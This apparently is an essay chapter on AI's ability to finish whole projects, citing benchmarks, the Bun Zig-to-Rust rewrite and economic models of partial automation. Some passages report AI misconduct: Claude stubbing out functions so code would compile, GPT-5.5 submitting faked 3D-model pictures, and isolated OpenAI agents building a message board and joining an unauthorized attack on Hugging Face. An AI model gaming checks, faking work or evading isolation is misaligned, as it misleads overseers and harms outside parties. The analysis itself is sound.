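Customers rarely pay for single tasks. A couple who hire a designer for a new kitchen want drawings a builder can work from. If the cupboards in the drawings don't fit the room, a correct price list and well-chosen colors hardly matter. An AI system could do well on most of the tasks in a project and still produce nothing anybody would buy. Evidence about whole projects doesn't settle whether AI can reach any of the three levels of impact, but it matters most for level 2, because AI does less of the work when people have to fix its projects.

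### Office documents and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI on single pieces of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work from their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product a professional made in response. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared products made by AI with the professional's, without being told which was which.

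*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects, including product designs, architectural plans and computer games. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who supplied the brief, the input files and the finished work. Three graders judged each AI version as a reasonable client would, and the majority decided.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
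|---|---|---|
| Graded sample | 220 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 categories of work |
| Average time a person needs | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| What counts as success | An expert rates the AI's work as good as the professional's or better | A reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |

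Both launch scores are out of date. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, from when the model had attempted only 218 projects. The July results don't include models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra.

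All the models GDPval compared at launch have successors too. OpenAI claims Astra leads in professional work, so 47.6% is almost certainly too low for today's best models.

The launch scores are still worth comparing, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 took both tests at about the same time. But the gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure how much worse AI does on projects than on single tasks, because the tests also differ in the kind of work and the grading. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, animation and sound. Research, writing and programming, where models were already strong, make up much less of it than of earlier tests. GDPval counts a loss for the AI if an expert slightly prefers the professional's memo, even if a manager would happily have used either.

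### What was wrong with the failed work

On GDPval, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file and didn't deliver it. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its documents to images and inspect them, which it could already do but usually didn't, the squares disappeared and its success rate rose by 5 percentage points.

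The faults on the Remote Labor Index were more serious. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI versions, missing or cut-off parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some versions had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, or a house that looked different from one view to the next.

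Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to agents that couldn't check and fix their work, particularly when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game. Of the four named deficits, grounding fits best, because an agent that can't tell whether a plan matches a sketch only weakly connects the drawing to the room. An eight-second video probably reflects the agent's tools more than its grasp of cause and effect.

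Better checking may also explain part of the improvement by July 2026. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new results, describes a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a better model.

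AI was much less reliable as the final judge. Automated graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model. A grader could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model itself.

Neither test covers the parts of a job that depend most on other people. GDPval leaves out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge or communication, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

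### Two thirds of the requirements

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather some of the context themselves. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, meaning they met about two thirds of the requirements in Epoch's grading scheme.

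That is an impressive score for real work, but meeting two thirds of the requirements doesn't mean completing two thirds of the projects. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional workflows, reports both the credit earned and the share of workflows passed. Astra earned 73.1% of the available credit but passed only 42.6% of the workflows. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, earned 77.4% and passed 45.9%.

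These figures also give a rough idea of how bad the failures were. If Astra got full marks on every workflow it passed, its average score on the other 57.4% was

(73.1 − 42.6) / 57.4 ≈ 53%.

So the typical failure had more wrong with it than one small slip. But marks are a poor guide to the effort needed to finish the job. An employee might correct a wrong total in a minute, or might have to start again because it came from the wrong year's accounts.

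### How long a task can AI manage?

Longer tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake. The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, called its time horizon, and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR collected more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. Task length here means the time a person needs, and a model that succeeds is usually several times faster.

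For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. A firm that needs better odds has to give it shorter tasks. Suppose that GPT-5 were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of t minutes would then be

0.5^(t/137),

which is 80% when t is about 44. On this assumption, the same model would have a horizon of over two hours for somebody who accepts even odds, but only 44 minutes for somebody who wants four successes in five.

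GPT-5's actual 80% horizon was probably shorter, because its success depended heavily on the particular task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. It presumably failed at some much shorter tasks too. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

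The longest horizons are also the least certain. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks are too easy for a model that scores near that limit, so its true horizon could be 20 hours or 100.

Even an accurate 16-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do two days of an employee's work. METR's tasks are precisely specified, and software can score the results. The people METR times are closer to new hires than to colleagues who know the project. AI does worse on messier tasks, and METR found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of software scoring it. Outside programming, the time a person needs may not be a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, projects that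 took people longer were not reliably harder for AI.

### Fifty steps in a row

A simple calculation suggests that AI will struggle with long projects until it becomes almost perfect. If a project has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins everything, the chance of success is

pⁿ.

With fifty steps, this gives

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%
0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

So a system that gets 98% of steps right would fail on most projects. Cutting its error rate from 2% to 0.1% would make it succeed on nearly all of them.

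The calculation assumes that nobody repairs a mistake and that each step's success is independent of the others. Both assumptions are usually wrong. A programmer who mistypes a name gets an error message and corrects it, and an AI agent can do the same. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 2% of steps but notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes before they do any damage. The share of steps that end in an unrepaired mistake is then

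2% × 5% = 0.1%,

so it would finish 95% of fifty-step projects although it is no more careful than before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 study in which METR introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and use of tools.

Mistakes can also depend on one another in ways that make a project more likely to fail. An architect who misreads the size of a plot at the start may do the next 49 steps perfectly and still design a house that doesn't fit. Starting the project again may not help, since models tend to repeat their mistakes. GPT-5 would probably have gained little from more attempts at the METR tasks that it failed every time.

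### Rewriting half a million lines of code

In May 2026, AI completed a project too large to succeed if mistakes simply accumulated. The developers of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, had written it in the programming language Zig. It had crashes and memory leaks of a kind that another language, Rust, largely prevents, so its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI translate the whole program into Rust.

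Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun's original code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Translating it into Rust took 11 days, from the start until the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on all platforms. Sumner supervised the work alone and used about 64 copies of Claude at a time, mostly a pre-release version of Fable 5. The work done before the new version was merged into the main codebase would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

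He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude recorded the results in a guide. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning.

None of the code worked at first. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's system divided among the copies of Claude. The next step was to run Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests worked for the old program and the new one. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

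Claude still needed a person to manage it. Early on, some copies disrupted one another's work by using commands that set aside or discarded changes in shared files. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the problem functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner rewrote the instructions to prevent such problems and left the repairs to Claude.

Claude's translation introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line in Bun both checked a result and updated a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust leaves out the equivalent line from the version that users receive, so the list was no longer updated there.

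Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and his account is partly an advertisement for the company's model. But he published detailed records of the work. He also says that Anthropic's popular programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found convincing evidence of this in the copy on his own computer.

### Two rejected research papers

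In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents also did a lot of competent engineering, but their projects failed. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for analyzing tables has learned to handle.

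Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days, $3,000 for using the model, extra computing power and web access. They had to produce a paper good enough for the conference, and the original researchers graded it.

The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People intervened only to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. However, the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

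Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original researchers' first attempts, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped six approaches in 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" because the agent had tested only a few possible signals.

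The agents could send drafts to another copy of the model that acted as a reviewer. None of its reviews recommended acceptance, and they included many of the objections that the researchers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't start again with better data. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. But their sample is only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. The team also discloses that some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team has published the reviews and most of the records so that others can judge.

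### Why did one project succeed?

The two cases used different models. In July's results on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 finished nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, so it might have written better papers too. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. But a weaker model is probably not the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, the even older Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own with similar agent software.

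The lack of continual learning, one of the deficits critics name, can't by itself explain why the papers failed and the Bun translation succeeded. It may have contributed to the failures, since the agents gradually lost track of their instructions as the software condensed their long histories. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, for example. But the copies of Claude that translated Bun didn't learn continually either. They worked from a written guide, and Sumner added a rule when something went wrong. The lack of continual learning may matter more when nobody maintains such rules.

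Weak world models and weak causal reasoning are harder to rule out as causes of the failure. The agents seemed to have a poor idea of what makes a paper worth publishing, which could count as a bad model of their field. They were also bad at designing experiments that can distinguish between two explanations, which requires causal reasoning. Yet they reasoned about causes well enough to find out why a rented computer kept crashing. The study's coauthors disagree about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get locked into an early belief. If experts can't agree on which ability was missing after reading the records, its absence would have been little help in predicting the failure.

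Missing context probably made some difference. Claude could consult the old program on nearly every decision about how the new Bun should behave. The research agents had a question and the published literature, but not the months of discussion behind the original papers. More context might have helped them see which objections were fatal. But they had thought of promising approaches and received many of the right criticisms, so a lack of feedback doesn't fully explain why they failed.

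The ease of checking seems to explain more. When one of Bun's tests failed, Claude could see which function had returned which wrong value, and it could run the test again after each repair. When a reviewer complains that an experiment uses hand-picked examples, the complaint is correct and useful, but the agent still doesn't know which better experiment would produce an interesting result. The research agents could detect failures but not repair them. In the fifty-step calculation, noticing a mistake helps only if the agent can repair it.

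Results from within AI research support this explanation, because the tasks being compared have similar subject matter. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model. Those agents could try a change, measure the result and keep whatever worked. But a fixed score also specifies the goal exactly, so we can't tell from these projects how much easy checking helped and how much the clear goal did. Researchers could test the two separately by giving agents another program to translate while withholding its tests.

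The Bun project is a whole-project counterexample to the necessity premise. Claude did most of what Sumner thinks would have taken three engineers a year, without learning on the job as they would have. How far this extends towards level 2 depends on how much office work comes with an equally complete specification and equally good checks. Bun's developers had produced both through five years of ordinary work. A company translating its old payroll system may be in the same position, but a company deciding which product to launch next has no earlier version to copy and no test to run before it spends the money.

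## What happens to a job when only some tasks are automated?

Translating Bun was a complete project but only part of Jarred Sumner's job, because somebody still has to decide what Bun should do next. Many employees will probably be in a similar position, with AI doing some of their tasks but not others. How firms handle the remaining tasks affects whether AI reaches level 1 or level 2. It also matters for the necessity premise, because critics often reason that if AI can't do one essential part of a job, it can't change the job much.

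### Counting the tasks

Economists usually describe a job as a bundle of tasks. In Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's 2019 version, a new technology displaces people from some tasks, while innovation creates others that people do better. Lower costs can also increase demand for the product. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers tasks the right place to start, because asking which of a nurse's activities AI can do is more informative than asking whether nursing is "safe".

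Researchers use the same approach to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI. They judge whether a language model could reduce the time each task takes, then combine these judgments into a score. Gans warns that such a score shows where AI might be useful, not how many jobs will disappear.

Suppose software takes over 40% of the hours in a ten-person law office. Simple subtraction leaves work for six people, but this assumes that the office has no more work than before. If nothing else changes,

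workers needed = current workers × (1 − share automated) × new output / old output.

Ten workers who had 40% of their work automated would all keep their jobs if lower prices brought in two thirds more work. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, everybody would do the remaining 10%. For them all to stay employed, output would have to grow tenfold. Demand for legal advice might grow that much if it became very cheap, but demand for tax returns won't.

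The formula also treats the remaining tasks as unchanged. Gans cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the more expert or the less expert part of a job. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the difficult exceptions remain. Fewer people can do what remains, so pay may rise while employment falls. If the software took over the hardest part instead, more people would qualify, and employment could rise while pay fell. Two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore change in opposite ways.

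### When a worse machine is worth using

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production, one bad component ruins a product even if the others work. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

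A simple example has only two tasks. A photographer takes pictures at a wedding and edits them, and the quality of the album is

quality of the pictures × quality of the editing.

The quality of each task equals the share of her working time she spends on it. Alone, she does best by splitting her time evenly, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Now suppose software does the editing at a quality of 0.5, the same as hers. She spends all her time on the pictures, which raises their quality to 1, so the album's quality doubles from 0.25 to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Even software that edits at 0.3, much worse than she did, raises the album to 0.3. If the software is free, it is worth using whenever its editing quality is above 0.25.

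When a job has more tasks, an even worse machine can still improve the product. Somebody who divides her time equally among four tasks reaches a quality of 0.25 on each. A machine that takes over one of them improves the product if its quality is above about 0.105, or 42% of hers. A firm can therefore gain from AI before the AI matches a person.

The worker is also still needed, since an album with no pictures is worthless however good the editing. Her contribution has become more valuable, and Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason. They conclude that exposure scores that add up tasks overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other like this.

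The result depends on how much better people get at a task when they have more time for it. Suppose quality were the square root of the time share, with each extra hour helping less. The photographer's quality would then be about 0.71 on each task and 0.5 overall. To improve on that, the software's editing quality would have to exceed 0.5, about 71% of hers. If extra time didn't help at all, the software would have to edit as well as she does. The focus mechanism is probably strong for a lawyer who has never had enough time to think about strategy, and weak for a cashier.

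Her job is also only as safe as the task she has left. Suppose a perfect album would sell for $2,000, she costs the studio $300, and the editing software works at a quality of 0.5. The studio earns $1,000 − $300 = $700 with her. Ignoring the cost of the robot, if a camera robot could take pictures at a quality of 0.8, the studio could sell albums of quality 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for $800 and save her wage. The studio would replace her even though the albums would be worse. With a robot at 0.7, it would earn the same $700 as it does with her.

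Partial automation can also come suddenly. Suppose a product takes three tasks to make and would be worth $10,000 if perfect. Machines can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.5, and each machine costs $1,000. The worker's wage is the same in every row.

| Tasks given to machines | Quality of the product | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓ ≈ 0.037 | $370 |
| One | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | $250 |
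| Two | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 | $500 |

A firm that considered each machine separately would buy neither, but it would gain by buying both. Gans and Goldfarb find more generally that firms may have to adopt tools in bundles even if the tools improve smoothly. So firms may hardly use a new tool because they haven't yet automated the tasks around it, rather than because the tool lacks an important ability.

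### Steps that come in a row

The order of the work matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain. Each step's output feeds into the next, and a person checks only the last.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, analyzes them, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the three middle steps as a chain, leaving her to check the draft. If the draft is wrong, AI tries again. The expected time she spends on a chain is

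time per attempt / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each q is the probability that AI gets one step right.

This can overturn the usual rule that each step should go to whoever does it best. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she can fetch the data by hand in 9 minutes. Asking AI for the data and checking it takes 10 minutes per attempt, and AI succeeds 90% of the time. Requesting and checking the report takes 20 minutes per attempt, and AI gets both the analysis and the draft right 80% of the time.

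| Arrangement | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Fetch the data by hand, chain the other two steps | 9 + 20 / 0.8 = 34 minutes |
| Fetch the data with AI and check them, chain the other two | 10 / 0.9 + 20 / 0.8 ≈ 36 minutes |
| Chain all three | 20 / (0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 28 minutes |

The data scientist would do better to fetch the data herself if that step stood alone, but adding it to the AI's chain of steps saves her 9 minutes of work and adds less than 3 minutes of failed attempts. Conversely, a person may keep a step that AI does well if the steps before and after it need her anyway. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing, where AI can research, draft slides and invent examples in one block, with tutoring, where the same activities alternate with questions to the student.

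A test of the model combined lists of each occupation's tasks, people's ratings of which tasks are exposed to AI, and Anthropic's data on how people use its models. As the model predicts, the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other. When two occupations have the same share of exposed steps, people use AI for less of the work in the one whose exposed steps are more scattered.

Neighboring steps may resemble each other, which would also make the steps done with AI cluster. To account for this, the study compared similar steps in different occupations and found that people were more likely to use AI for a step when they also used it for the neighboring ones. This is better evidence, but a GPT model supplied the order of the steps, so the data may not reflect how people really work.

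The model's weakest assumption is probably that checking the final output always reveals a failure and takes no longer when AI has done more of the work. If AI fetches last year's data by mistake, the report may still read well. A data scientist who had fetched the data herself might notice that something is missing. A firm that gives AI a longer chain of tasks loses this safeguard, and the loss doesn't show up in its time records.

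### How firms redraw jobs

Once AI has taken over some steps of a job, a firm can change who does the rest, but each arrangement has a drawback. A lawyer who does her own filing spends time on work that a lower-paid clerk could do. If she hands it over, she has to explain the case, and the clerk has to understand enough of it to file the papers correctly.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks. In their model, a job costs the skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes, including the time to hand the work to the next person. Three workers, each doing one task, would cost 9 units if hand-overs took no time. With the hand-over times in their example, they cost 18.5, but the total falls to 18 if a single, more skilled worker does the first two tasks. That worker is overqualified for half of her work, but she doesn't have to hand anything over until she has finished both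 tasks.

AI could therefore change jobs without automating anything. In the same example, handing over the first task takes 3 units of time. If an AI system wrote good enough notes to reduce that to 1, three separate workers would cost only 12.5, and the firm would split the combined job again. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, likewise finds that AI can rearrange jobs just by reducing the context people lose when they pass on work.

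In Gans's model, automating part of a job tends to split the job if the machine has a standardized interface, because someone else can then run it. Automation can broaden the job if the machine only works well for someone who knows the context. Keeping a senior job intact can also eliminate a junior one. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to review documents may keep a varied, well-paid job while the paralegal who used to review them loses hers. Researchers who looked only at lawyers would conclude that AI had displaced nobody.

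### Coordination as a separate threshold

So far a person has always organized the work. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation depends on whether AI systems can organize it among themselves. Their longer paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), presents their model, which separates two kinds of capability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others without losing information or working toward conflicting goals.

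A firm with more competent workers produces more at any size. Better coordination instead allows it to grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings cancel out the benefits of dividing the work. In the paper's numerical example, the most productive number of workers is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is their average coordination.

| Average coordination (c) | Best size of a firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (human specialists) | 6 |
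| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Making AI workers twice as good at every task wouldn't change how many of them the best firm would have, because competence doesn't appear in the formula. But if the measure of their coordination rose above 1, each additional AI worker would make the others more productive, and one giant firm could take over a large market. Human firms stay below this threshold because people have limited attention, private ambitions and unwritten knowledge. Imas and colleagues think copies of one AI model need not have those limits, since they could share a goal and pass on everything they know about the work.

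There is good evidence that AI agents were recently poor at coordinating their work. In 2025 studies that the paper cites, teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost context when passing on work, and adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that coordination among agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs.

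Agents can sometimes coordinate extensively, though not always in ways their developers want. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another built their own message board, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues cite this as a breakdown of control. It is also a reason not to assume that copies of a model can't organize themselves.

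Coordination is in effect a fifth ability on the list of things AI is said to need. But the model allows for substantial effects without it. In an example with 12 specialists and two coordinators, wages change as follows, expressed as multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI.

| AI in the economy | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as good as the average person at both tasks and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 |
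| Better than everybody at the tasks, average at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, specialists earn 30% less, although all 14 people still have work. In the third, they earn 91% less, and AI still hasn't crossed the coordination threshold. Most people would say that such an economy had been transformed. In this model, AI must cross the threshold for giant AI firms to emerge, but it can have very large effects on pay without crossing it. Imas, posting on Substack as aleximas, expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets.

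The numbers in the table come from assumptions chosen for illustration and are not forecasts. All the AI in the table also coordinates at least as well as the average person, but the evidence on agent teams suggests current systems don't. A firm can still use agents that coordinate poorly if a person or ordinary software organizes them, as Sumner did for Bun.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists became the standard example of workers AI would soon replace. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison, Narayanan wrote that radiology had embraced AI and its workforce was growing anyway. He added that he knew of no specific task at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggested that the view of jobs as bundles of tasks might be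 incomplete.

Another explanation is that AI had automated less than his remark implies. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a chest scan. According to the version in Understanding AI, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's cases. A commenter there who described himself as a radiologist agreed that the tools help with simple, tedious tasks but said they were nowhere close to complex, "big picture" diagnosis. If he is right, Narayanan left an important task off his list.

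The chain model may explain why the narrow tools save so little time. After software counts the nodules in a scan, a radiologist still has to look through the whole scan for other findings. Because she does the steps before and after the automated one herself, she can't give AI several steps in a row and check only the final result.

Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job, so even perfect image-reading software wouldn't eliminate the profession, though it could make it considerably smaller. A reader of the *Works in Progress* article pointed out that, by the article's own figures, radiologists spend 36.4% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that and nothing else changed, a hospital with the same number of patients would need about 36% fewer radiologists. It could keep them all if it treated 57% more patients, since 1 / (1 − 0.364) ≈ 1.57.

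The law prevents a direct test, because patients are not legally allowed to replace a human radiologist with AI (West, 2025, *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*). The growing workforce is therefore consistent with the focus mechanism, weak software, rising demand and legal protection, and we can't tell from it which matters most. It does show that good results on individual findings were not enough to predict employment, which counts against Hinton's method of forecasting. But it is weak evidence that AI needs some human ability, because hospitals have not been allowed to try working without radiologists.

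Hospitals may instead change what radiologists do. Gans describes how a hospital where AI reads the images could create one broad clinical job that combines advising other doctors with supervising the software, or split these tasks between a senior doctor and a technical specialist. A proposal described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* would sort cases by complexity, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others alone and the two sharing the rest. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind it, says radiologists are now afraid to trust AI fully but too reliant on it to ignore it.

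### Software

Programming is a better test than radiology in one respect, because no law requires a person to write the code. Its tasks are also easier to automate in long chains. In the Bun translation, tests took the place of a person approving each file. This is roughly what the chain model predicts when many neighboring steps suit AI and the result is easy to check at the end.

The remaining work also fit the focus mechanism, because Sumner could concentrate on the instructions, where a mistake would have spoiled thousands of lines. The translation didn't necessarily take work away from any engineers, since Bun's owner might never have paid people to do it. In this case, AI may mainly have increased how much software work gets done.

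Most software is harder to automate from end to end than a translation, because programmers also have to find out what customers want, agree on a design, review changes and get the product into use. These steps limit the gain from faster coding, as building limited the gain from faster writing in Ramani and Wang's example. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the work behind each new release of a program. If AI made that part instantaneous and nothing else changed, the same team could produce at most

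1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

times as many releases, however much code it wrote. If AI produced three times as much code and people still had to review all of it, the gain would be smaller. Counting lines of code would then greatly exaggerate the economic effect. Customers might also not want more releases, in which case even the number of releases would overstate it.

Such a limit restrains AI's contribution only until firms change the other steps too. A company could write more of its tests in advance, or let AI release small, easily reversed changes without review. It could make these decisions about organization and risk without Claude gaining any new ability.

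### Do the missing abilities predict what is left?

If AI's lack of world models or causal reasoning determined which tasks stay with people, the remaining tasks should mostly be those that need these abilities. In radiology, some of the remaining tasks fit this prediction. Complex diagnosis often requires a doctor to work out which disease could have caused several findings, and rare conditions are a typical example of a long tail of unusual cases.

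Radiologists also still have to reject false alarms, a task that has less to do with the abilities critics say AI lacks. Smithsonian Magazine points out that any test for an uncommon disease will produce many false alarms, because most of the people tested are healthy. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 patients have a disease, and software detects 95 of them but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. It will produce 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms will be right. A person with the same error rates would have the same problem. A second source of information helps, such as a different scan or the patient's history, and a hospital could give some of that to the software too.

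Other tasks remain for reasons unrelated to understanding. The law requires a radiologist, and patients may prefer to hear bad news from a person. In software, Sumner's work on the rules fits the claim that AI lacks continual learning. But the agents discarded one another's changes because they failed to coordinate, and he could probably have prevented some of this by giving each agent its own copy of the files.

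Knowing which abilities AI lacks therefore helps predict some of what people will keep doing, but it isn't enough to forecast a job's future. That also depends on whether an automatable step is next to others that can be automated, whether the software has a standard interface, and whether the remaining worker will do better with more time. Under the chain model, AI will sometimes take over even steps that people do better.

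The remaining tasks may still limit how much a firm, or a whole economy, can produce. But level 2 depends on the work AI performs, not on the jobs it eliminates. If editing was half of a photographer's work, software that takes it over has automated half of what she used to do, even though she still works full time and the software can't take pictures.

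## How much growth can partial automation bring?

A wedding studio whose software edits every picture instantly still can't sell albums for more weddings than its photographers can shoot. An economy that automates only some of its tasks faces a similar limit, because output also depends on the tasks left to people. A weak link is an essential task that limits total output however well the other tasks are done. Weak links matter for all three levels of impact, but most for level 3, a lasting acceleration of growth.

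Economists measure how much such limits restrict output with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Suppose translation becomes 100 times cheaper relative to nursing. If σ is 0.5, the economy will use 100^0.5 = 10 times as much translation for each hour of nursing, so spending on translation relative to nursing will fall to a tenth of its previous level. As long as σ is below one, tasks take up a smaller share of total spending as they get cheaper, and even an unlimited amount of translation would leave output finite. If σ were one or higher, unlimited translation alone could make output unlimited, which is hard to believe.

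The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that σ is 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. In their framework, these values are upper limits for σ. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to about 3.0% now, although computing power grew enormously. If σ is below one, this share should fall as computing power grows.

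### What free automation would add

A simple model shows how much partial automation could bring. Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, and people do all of them equally well. If yᵢ is the amount of task i, output is

Y = [average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

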